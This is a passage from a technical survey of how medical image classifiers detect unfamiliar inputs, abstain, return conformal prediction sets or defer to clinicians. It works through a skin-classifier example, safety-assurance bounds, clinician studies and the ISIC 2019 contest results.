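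Training can also reduce the problem. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, without increasing its errors on ordinary pictures. But its average confidence on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, stayed at 76.4%. The CIFAR-100 result is more relevant to a clinic, because an unlisted disease will look more like eczema than like noise.

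### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection methods are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. Most compute a single score for each input and compare it with a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Researchers also report the AUC, which here is the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

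The simplest score is the highest class probability:

s(x) = max over k of P(k|x)

A classifier's top probability measures how clearly one class leads the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. That is absurd as a statement of confidence, but real digits usually scored higher still, so the score separated digits from noise fairly well (AUC 0.90). It worked much less well when the unfamiliar data were similar to the training data. For a model that had learned parts of speech from newspaper text, the AUC for detecting words from blogs was only 0.61.

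Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the overall level of the class scores z, which softmax discards. The energy, in its basic form, is

E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

and the detector flags inputs with high energy. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 and scores of −6, −9 and −10 both give eczema 94%, but their energies are −4.07 and 5.93. The idea is that training raises the score of the correct class on familiar inputs, which tends to lower their energy. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave top probabilities of 1.00 to a familiar picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

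Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy reduced the share that passed as familiar from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that let 95% of familiar images through. Energy fails when an unfamiliar input gets a high score for some known class. The argument about scaling applies here too, because if the leading class's score keeps rising as the input is scaled up, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar.

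A third approach uses the network's internal features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features h(x) lie from the nearest class average μ_c:

M(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, squared and negated so that familiar inputs score higher. The matrix Σ describes how widely the training features spread around their class averages in each direction, and its inverse rescales distances by that spread. A gap of 6 units counts as 3 where the typical spread is 2, but as 1 where the typical spread is 6. The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

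Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers, again setting the threshold to pass 95% of familiar images. Using the highest class probability, they flagged 32% of the house numbers as unfamiliar. Using the distance alone, they flagged 55%, and this rose to 96% when they also used features from earlier layers and slightly adjusted each image before scoring it.

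Measuring an input's distance from the training data does not help if the model gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the network to learn the difference between cats and dogs, because no label depended on it. A classifier that has never had to separate eczema from scabies could also lack the features to tell them apart.

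### What a detector can learn from familiar data

A better score might fix some of these failures. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines how far this could go for algorithms that see only familiar examples during training. Roughly, it calls detection learnable over a range of situations if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of them as examples accumulate. It proves that in several settings no algorithm can do this, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the results.

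One obstacle to detection is overlap, where the same input could belong either to a class the model was trained on or to one it wasn't. Suppose a photograph of red, scaly skin could show eczema or scabies, and the classifier has no label for scabies. A detector makes the fewest errors by letting such photographs through in a clinic where scabies is rare, but by flagging them during an outbreak. Training photographs of eczema, psoriasis and ringworm contain no information about how common scabies is at the clinic.

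Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because unfamiliar inputs may lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, in places the training examples do not rule out. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

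Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that this theory is more pessimistic than practice, where detectors often do reasonably well. They relaxed the definition so that the number of examples needed may vary from one situation to another. They proved that even under this definition, a lack of overlap alone does not make detection learnable. But detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always separated by at least some known distance. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the region where familiar inputs lie. Detection is also learnable if there is no overlap and the probability density of either group varies smoothly.

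Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and the usual tests have such convenient properties. This seems a plausible way to reconcile the theorems with the experiments. Pictures of house numbers are very different from pictures of animals and vehicles, while pictures of dogs are similar to pictures of cats.

Data collected after deployment do not remove the difficulty unless someone labels them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that reset their own threshold as new inputs arrive. If a clinic's photographs begin to look less familiar, the cause could be a harmless change, such as a new camera, or an influx of patients with a disease outside the model's list. The paper proves that harmless drift and this kind of contamination can produce exactly the same scores. When they do, no procedure can tell them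 apart unless someone establishes what some of the patients actually have.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues think the problem is more basic than the choice of score. A detector based on class probabilities measures whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and one based on features measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

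Models can be unsure about familiar inputs. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contain several objects that each have their own label. Models are unsure about these pictures with good reason, and scores based on class probabilities separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce confident answers. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with each threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too.

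One common remedy is to add an extra class for "none of these". In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An extra class works when developers can predict what kind of unfamiliar input the model will receive.

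Another remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This disagreement reflects how little data the networks have seen. They come to agree as they train on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Training a network to be unsure about varied unfamiliar images improved detection on most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which a useful model should handle. Larger models improved slowly.

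Another approach is to estimate p(x), how common an input is among the familiar data, and flag rare inputs. But by Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x|unfamiliar)/p(x). An unusual photograph of eczema, for example, may be rare in the training data but even rarer among photographs of other diseases. p(x) therefore can't determine whether an input is likely to be unfamiliar without some knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

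The title of Li and colleagues' paper claims more than the evidence supports, since the scores do catch many inputs that are clearly different, and Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes helps. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports their narrower point that familiar data do not show which features will matter. Across 19 test settings, Balachandran recorded how networks' internal features changed when parts of the network were switched off. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs could use these changes to separate them from familiar ones, with an AUC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors fitted only to familiar data did worse because, although the changes contained the necessary information, familiar data did not show which changes to use.

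### How use outside the scope limits safety

Engineers who must show that a system is safe have to allow for whatever the detector misses. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, derive a simple bound. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its safety target. A model's scope is the range of uses that its tests cover. If q is the share of uses outside the scope, then

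P(failure) ≤ P(failure | in scope) × (1 − q) + q

The exact formula would multiply the last q by the failure rate outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues set that rate to one, because infinitely many inputs fall outside the scope and nobody can test a representative sample of them.

Suppose the skin classifier fails in 1% of uses within its scope, and 5% of its uses are outside that scope. The bound is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.0595, or about 6%, and five of those six percentage points come from use outside the scope. Halving the model's error rate would lower the bound only to about 5.5%, while halving the share of uses outside the scope would lower it to about 3.5%. The bound is the worst case and does not predict how many patients will be harmed. Many doctors who prescribe based on the classifier's label will choose a suitable cream anyway, but testing the classifier's diagnoses does not show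 how many.

A check during use can lower the bound if developers know what share of the out-of-scope uses it catches. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car system built to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. If half of its out-of-scope uses happen abroad and a GPS check catches 99% of those, the check removes 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses.

Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to produce such a figure for advanced detectors that compare inputs with the training data. Developers can measure how often these detectors raise false alarms and can rank them on test collections, but they have no representative sample of inputs from outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues still recommend the detectors as a last line of defence, but do not rely on them in the calculation. This fits the learnability results, because a detector's performance depends on unfamiliar inputs that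 nobody has yet seen.

### When only the question changes

The doctor in the opening example is an even harder case for a detector, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose some doctors photograph rashes to identify the disease and others to choose a treatment, with the same camera and the same mix of patients. Any score computed from the photograph alone then has the same distribution in both groups. Its AUC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5, and a threshold that passes 95% of the diagnosis photographs also passes 95% of the treatment photographs. Better features, more data or a larger model would not change this.

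*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares 40 detection methods and describes each as a function S(x) of the input x. It defines the shift that new classes cause as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays about the same. A change of task from diagnosis to treatment fits this definition as an extreme case, in which P(x) does not change at all.

More elaborate scores would not help either. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, except in special cases, any detector that reduces an input to one number will miss some changes in the data. Several numbers can reveal more of them, but only if the inputs have changed. In practice the inputs might change a little. For example, if doctors ask about treatment mainly when a rash is severe, a detector could flag somewhat more of those photographs, but it would be responding to severity and would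 miss the same question about a mild rash.

An accident in Balachandran's work suggests that a detector can miss inputs outside a model's task if they resemble its training data. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector meant to flag memos as unfamiliar had an AUC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The test had designated memos as unfamiliar even though the network had trained on them, so the detector was working correctly when it treated them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUC rose to 0.911.

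With a language model, the question is part of the input, so a detector could in principle flag an unfamiliar one. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that such models train in several stages on different data, so an input can be familiar relative to one stage and unfamiliar relative to another. Questions about steroid creams are probably common in the general text of the first stage, so a detector that compares a question with that text would not flag them, even if nobody had ever tested the model's advice on steroid creams.

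Even a visible change of task can go undetected. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 96.3% accuracy. They then gave it pairs from QNLI, a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question. At the usual threshold, scores based on the model's uncertainty classified more than 92% of these pairs as familiar.

If nothing in the photograph indicates that the question has changed, the check has to happen where someone uses the output to make a decision. In the clinic, that could be in the prescribing software. When a doctor orders a steroid cream and cites the classifier's label as the justification, the software could compare that use with the tool's intended use and ask for evidence about the treatment. Like the GPS check, this relies on a fact that the model's input lacks. The clinic could audit a sample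 of prescriptions to estimate how many such uses the check catches. It would miss a doctor who reads "eczema, 94%" on the screen and writes the prescription by hand.

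## How models are made to abstain or hand a case over

Out-of-distribution detectors flag unusual inputs, but classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary ones, such as a photograph of eczema that looks like psoriasis. Three main methods can help a model avoid giving a single unreliable answer in such cases. Selective prediction withholds answers with low confidence, conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, and learning to defer passes the case to a person who is likely to do better. All three address errors on the question the model was built to answer.

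### Selective prediction

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example from the diagnosis of blood cancer. A classifier examines a cell from a patient's bone marrow and returns a 52% probability that it is a plasma cell and 48% that it is another kind. The share of plasma cells helps determine whether the patient is diagnosed with multiple myeloma and starts chemotherapy. Software that reports only the top label shows "plasma cell" and hides that the two probabilities were nearly equal. Gitau argues that the model should leave such cells to an expert.

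Chow's rule gives the confidence a model needs before it should answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the top answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when 1 − p is less than d, and the costs are equal when 1 − p equals d. The model should therefore answer only when

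p ≥ 1 − d

If an expert's review is a tenth as bad as an error, the model answers only if its top probability is at least 90%. "Eczema, 94%" passes because its expected loss is 0.06, less than the 0.1 for a review. The bone marrow cell has an expected loss of 0.48, so it goes to the expert. With three classes, the top probability is always at least one third, so a model that follows the rule never abstains if a review is more than two thirds as bad as an error.

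C. K. Chow studied abstention in character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites both papers. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of abstaining, d, vary from case to case. For example, d might be higher at night, when no dermatologist is on duty, and the threshold would then be lower.

An imprecise probability does no harm if it falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with d = 0.2, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, because both are above 80%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore a little too strict in objecting that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice. An overconfident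 model, however, puts many cases on the wrong side of the threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more cases for someone else. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Answer every case | Answer the most confident 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 1,000 | 800 |
| Errors among them | 100 (10%) | 32 (4%) |
| Cases passed on | 0 | 200 |
| Total cost if d = 0.1 | 100 | 52 |

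Of the 200 cases the model hands over, it would have got 68 wrong and 132 right. Abstaining avoids those 68 errors but adds a penalty of 200 × d, where d is the penalty for one abstention and an error counts as 1, so it is worthwhile if d is below 0.34.

Researchers call the share of cases answered the coverage, which here is 80%. The model had 900 right answers, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered 800 cases without error. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the shortfall from a perfect ranking, which is four percentage points in this example, to five sources: inputs that are truly ambiguous, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that rank cases badly, small samples, and practical problems such as incomplete training or a change in the data.

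Better calibration does little to reduce the shortfall. If recalibration lowers the model's confidence in one case from 94% to 85% and in another from 90% to 80%, their order is the same, and the 800 cases with the highest confidence are still the same. Calibration does matter for a fixed threshold such as Chow's, because it changes how many cases pass. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that the most common recalibration method made confidence more accurate but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because this changed the ranking.

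Developers can also obtain a guarantee for the answers a model gives. They collect new cases with known diagnoses and look for a threshold λ at which, with a chosen high probability,

P(answer is right | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate they will accept. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tried this on images of skin lesions and of tissue from lymph nodes. The accuracy they could guarantee depended on the task and on how many labelled images they had. Beyond a certain point, a stricter threshold made the guarantee weaker, because too few answered cases remained to estimate the accuracy.

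Such a threshold may not hold for data that differ from the data used to set it. If a clinic sets it on last year's patients and then changes its camera, the error rate among the answered cases may no longer be 4%. Rabanser and Papernot tested cancer detection on images from a hospital outside the training data and found a larger shortfall. They describe selective classifiers under such shifts as "over-confidently wrong", because abstaining no longer separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

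Abstention can also widen gaps between groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested it on five datasets that contain misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube rather than the fluid. It then misses the condition in patients without a tube, who may not yet have a diagnosis.

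Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases, but accuracy for the lowest-scoring groups improved less or got worse. In a test on pairs of sentences, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a test on hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell.

A threshold lowers accuracy in a group when the model is confident about its mistakes there. Suppose a classifier is right about 60 of 100 patients in a group, and a threshold removes 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Only half of the remaining 60 answers are right, so accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once they had trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. But that training requires knowing which group each example belongs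 to, and developers often don't.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction keeps the uncertainty visible by returning several answers when one is not enough. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which works with any trained classifier:

1. Collect n new cases with known answers, which the classifier did not see in training.
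2. Give each case the score s = 1 − (the probability the classifier gave to the true answer). A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, return every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the skin clinic has 99 photographs with confirmed diagnoses and chooses α = 0.1. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the set includes every disease with a probability of at least 4%. The photograph with 93.6% for eczema, 4.7% for psoriasis and 1.7% for ringworm then gets the set {eczema, psoriasis}. The cut-off is this low because the classifier is often confident and wrong. A better classifier would produce lower scores, which would raise the cut-off and make the sets smaller.

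The guarantee, setting aside tied scores, is

1 − α ≤ P(true answer in set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

or between 90% and 91% for the clinic. This probability is also called coverage, but it measures how often the set contains the true answer, not how many cases the model answers.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 others, the new patient's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true disease. This guarantee does not depend on how good the classifier is. It would hold even if the classifier's probabilities were random noise, but the sets would then be large random selections of diseases.

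The argument does need exchangeability, meaning that the probability of the data must be the same whatever order the patients come in. New cameras can break this condition, and so can a change in how common each disease is. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when researchers moved models for chronic kidney disease to a different hospital population, sets meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time did so only 22% to 25% of the time. Two of the models nearly always returned a single answer, which looked decisive but was wrong for about three quarters of patients.

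The paper recommends using conformal prediction to detect such changes. This can work only after someone has confirmed the diagnoses of a sample of the new patients, because calculating coverage requires them.

Thresholds sometimes transfer better. *CARE* (2026), which uses related methods to limit omissions in medical summaries, applied thresholds from one clinical dataset to another. The error rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds were already cautious, which left room for the change. However, the formal guarantee no longer applied, and the paper advises recalibrating for each new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee on tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals by recalibrating with 1,000 of the new images.

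Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Sets that contain the true answer for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients would still meet a 90% target overall (0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%). In their own test on seven kinds of skin lesion, the sets contained the true answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often than promised for the other six, including melanoma. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage does not guarantee coverage for subgroups. Calibrating separately for each group would help, but a clinic may not have enough cases of a rare disease to do so.

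The set can contain only answers on the classifier's list. If 15% of the clinic's patients have scabies and scabies is not on the list, the set can contain the true disease for at most 85% of patients. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that coverage can fall below 1 − α by as much as the probability of a new label. Their remedy is a "joker", a symbol in the set that stands for every disease not yet seen.

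The method for deciding when the joker is necessary builds on an old way of estimating the chance of meeting a new species. If many diseases in the clinic's records appear only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. With five such diseases among 100 patients, the classical estimate gives a 5% chance that the next patient will have a disease not yet in the records. This works only if the records are a fair sample of the clinic's patients. A developer who removed unlisted diseases from the calibration data would also remove the evidence that more of them may appear.

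A set with several diseases can prompt a doctor to investigate further, but conformal prediction does not guarantee anything about the sets that contain a single disease. Mehrtens and colleagues show this for a test with two possible answers and a target of 90%. Two very different outcomes would meet that target. The method could return one correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and one wrong answer for 10%. It could also return both answers for 90% and one wrong answer for 10%, so that every definite answer was wrong.

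When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven types of skin lesion into benign and malignant, most prediction sets at high coverage contained both kinds, so they gave little help with the most important decision, whether a lesion is malignant. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that the theory does not define how a person should best use a set. A doctor who sees {eczema, psoriasis} knows that both are plausible but not how plausible each is, which a calibrated probability would show.

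### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue in *Predict Responsibly* that a model's decision to abstain should depend on who takes over the case, whereas selective prediction gives every abstention the same penalty. Their example is a model for detecting melanoma that does poorly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

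Learning to defer therefore trains a second function, r(x), which sends a case to the human when it equals 1 and leaves it with the model when it equals 0. Training tries to minimise the expected loss of the whole system:

E[(1 − r(x)) × (model's loss) + r(x) × (human's loss)]

If each error costs 1, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best rule is to defer when the human is more likely than the model to be right about that case. More recent work such as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee β for consulting each expert, which can represent the expert's time. The rule then becomes: defer when

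P(human right | x) − β > P(model right | x)

If the human is always right, learning to defer is the same as Chow's rule with d = β. Otherwise, either rule can hand over a case that the other leaves with the model. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about a lesion and the doctor 60%. Chow's rule with a 90% threshold hands the case to the doctor, while learning to defer leaves it with the model. If the model is instead 92% likely to be right, the doctor 99%, and the fee is 0.03, Chow's rule leaves the case with the model, while learning to defer hands it to the doctor.

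Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, by adding a "defer" output to the network and rewarding the network for choosing it on cases the expert got right. The classifier can then specialise in cases the expert tends to get wrong. In their example, there are two groups of patients and the classifier is too simple to fit both. When trained alone, it fits a compromise that does badly on both groups, but when trained with an expert who is always right about the larger group, it can fit the smaller one. Such a classifier would be a poor choice for a hospital that later used it without the expert.

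Mozannar and Sontag's main guarantee, called consistency, is that a system which minimises their training loss perfectly, with no limit on the functions it can learn, also follows the best deferral rule. This makes the training method sound, but it does not limit the error rate of a particular system trained on a few hundred cases.

An expert's performance is often harder to estimate than the model's, because it requires records of what particular experts decided. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, note that researchers usually simulate these decisions. Their dataset had readings from up to ten radiologists, but different radiologists had read different X-rays, so they pooled the readings into one average expert. On these data, ordinary deferral was no more accurate than the AI alone, but a version that could also show the radiologist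 the AI's output did much better.

Madras and colleagues were more hopeful that a system trained on some decision-makers would work for others, because people tend to make similar mistakes. That may be true of common mistakes, but when a clinic replaces an experienced dermatologist with a trainee, the model's accuracy has to be compared with the trainee's instead. To account for experts' biases, Madras and colleagues also want the system to defer less often for a group of patients if the doctor is less accurate for that group.

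An expert's accuracy can also change within a day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites data in which radiologists' recall on mammograms, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They would find more cancers than a model with 72% recall at the start of the session, but fewer by the end. Most deferral methods assume that the expert's performance is constant, although deferring more cases may itself lower it. Deferral also requires expert time, which comes to ten hours if a system defers 200 of 1,000 cases and each takes three minutes.

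People may also decide differently when they know that a model has abstained on a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. An AI predicted each condition separately. For one group, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

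| Decisions where the AI was wrong or withheld | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy was seven points lower than without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken an abstention on a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though every participant in that group had ticked a box confirming that an abstention did not mean this.

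The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used AI tools at work and 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. The study was also an online survey, and doctors may take more care with real patients. Still, the results cast doubt on the common shortcut of measuring how well experts do without AI and assuming they will do equally well on the cases a model hands them. Researchers should instead measure experts' accuracy on cases where the experts know the model has abstained.

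### The three methods and the steroid cream

Suppose the makers of the skin classifier add all three methods, and each works perfectly for naming the disease. The doctor still wants to know whether to prescribe a steroid cream.

With selective prediction, the model's confidence might correctly rank diagnoses by how likely they are to be right, but rank patients in the reverse order of their need for the cream. Suppose photographs of mild eczema typically get 97% confidence and photographs of severe eczema 91%, because severe eczema looks more like psoriasis. In the invented clinic records, the cream helped severe cases twice as much as mild ones. A 95% threshold would then show the label for the patients the cream helps least and withhold it for those it helps most.

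Conformal prediction guarantees only that the set usually contains the true disease. To get the same guarantee for treatments, the clinic would need to know the best treatment for each of its 99 calibration patients, but its records show how each patient did on only one treatment. It could use the doctors' prescriptions as the true answers instead. Then 90% of the time the set would contain the treatment the doctor would have prescribed, whether or not that treatment was good.

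Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, partly shift the focus from diagnoses to decisions. They point out that a set of possible diagnoses can contain the true one while the action chosen from it is harmful, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up. Their method penalises such actions and then tests, on separate data, how often they occur among patients with serious disease. On a public collection of skin images, they certified a rate below 5% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma together, but refused to certify it for squamous cell carcinoma alone, despite seeing no errors in 42 cases.

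For a single test at the usual 95% confidence level, zero errors in 42 cases is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Li and Yu tested many candidate rules at once, which raised their upper limit to 21.6%. Reporting this limit is welcome, but the actions were referral routes rather than drugs. Experts set the penalty for each action for each disease, and Li and Yu had no data on patient outcomes.

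Learning to defer could make things worse for the doctor in the example, who was unsure what the rash was. The classifier is probably better than the doctor at naming the rash, so the system returns "eczema" instead of deferring. Comparing the two only on naming the rash leaves out everything else the doctor may know about the patient.

Abstaining on the treatment question requires estimating the treatment's effect and how uncertain that estimate is. In *B-Learner* (2023), the system recommends for or against a treatment only if the interval for its effect on the patient excludes zero, and otherwise defers to an expert. For example, it recommends the cream if the interval for the increase in a patient's chance of clear skin runs from 5 to 25 percentage points, but leaves the decision to the doctor if the interval runs from −4 to 18. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect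 Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) widens the interval when the data include few similar patients or when an unrecorded common cause could account for the apparent effect.

Both papers tested the rule on data with simulated outcomes for each treatment, because nobody could have counted the wrong recommendations with real patients. Developers would need records of treatments and results to use the rule in the clinic. They would also have to assume a number for how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced who got the cream, because they could not calculate it from the records.

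## Experiments with medical image classifiers outside their training

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which keeps a large public archive of skin images, held a contest for classifiers that could name eight kinds of skin lesion and recognise when an image showed none of them. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) describe the contest and its results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. Entrants received 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona, each labelled with one of the eight diagnoses, such as melanoma or an ordinary mole. The 8,238 test images covered the same diagnoses and a ninth category, "not trained", for everything else, including scars, infections and inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis. Entrants knew they had to flag images in this category, but the training data contained no examples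 of it.

### The "not trained" category

Sixty-four teams submitted 129 sets of predictions based on images alone. Their median accuracy was 1% on the "not trained" images, compared with 84% for moles and 65% for melanoma. The winning team trained its system on a ninth class, using pictures it had collected of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes. Other teams added a reject option to an eight-class model, or measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the classes. None of these methods helped much. The winning system flagged 1.6% of the "not trained" images, and the top 25 averaged 11%, the same as random guessing among nine categories.

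The top 25 classifiers gave 47.1% of these images a cancer label: 32.4% basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. For inflammatory diseases, the group that includes eczema, they gave the label "basal cell carcinoma" 36% of the time and "not trained" 10% of the time. Combalia and colleagues suspect colour is the reason, because basal cell carcinomas and most of the "not trained" lesions are pink. If doctors had ordered biopsies based on these labels, nearly half of these patients could have had an unnecessary biopsy.

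Eighteen dermatologists took a version of the same test. They practised on 90 training images and then gave 2,460 ratings of 1,269 test images. The table shows the share each group got right for six of the nine categories.

| Category | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
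| Actinic keratosis (a pre-cancer) | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

In a batch of 30 images, the dermatologists got 15.7 right on average and the best algorithms about 19. The top three algorithms were also better than the average dermatologist at separating malignant from benign lesions, though the best dermatologists beat them.

The top three algorithms did worse on the "not trained" images than the algorithms as a whole. The scoring may partly explain this. The contest ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category, so a team that ignored the ninth category, "not trained", lost at most 11 points, while flagging images freely risked losing points on the other eight.

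Most of the drop in scores on the harder images came from input shift rather than unfamiliar diseases, even though the training data included images from both Vienna and Barcelona. Median balanced accuracy was 68% on the Vienna test images, which came from an older benchmark, and 49% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had chosen to be closer to clinical practice. Including the "not trained" images lowered the Barcelona figure to 42%, which is about what one would expect from averaging in a ninth category with almost no right answers.

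A retrospective contest cannot show what would happen in a clinic. Nobody acted on the labels, so the unnecessary biopsies are a projection. The dermatologists saw only still images and could not examine the patients, which may partly explain why they missed three quarters of the "not trained" cases. The organisers also decided how common each category was, and the images had no labels for skin tone.

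### Skin classifiers since 2019

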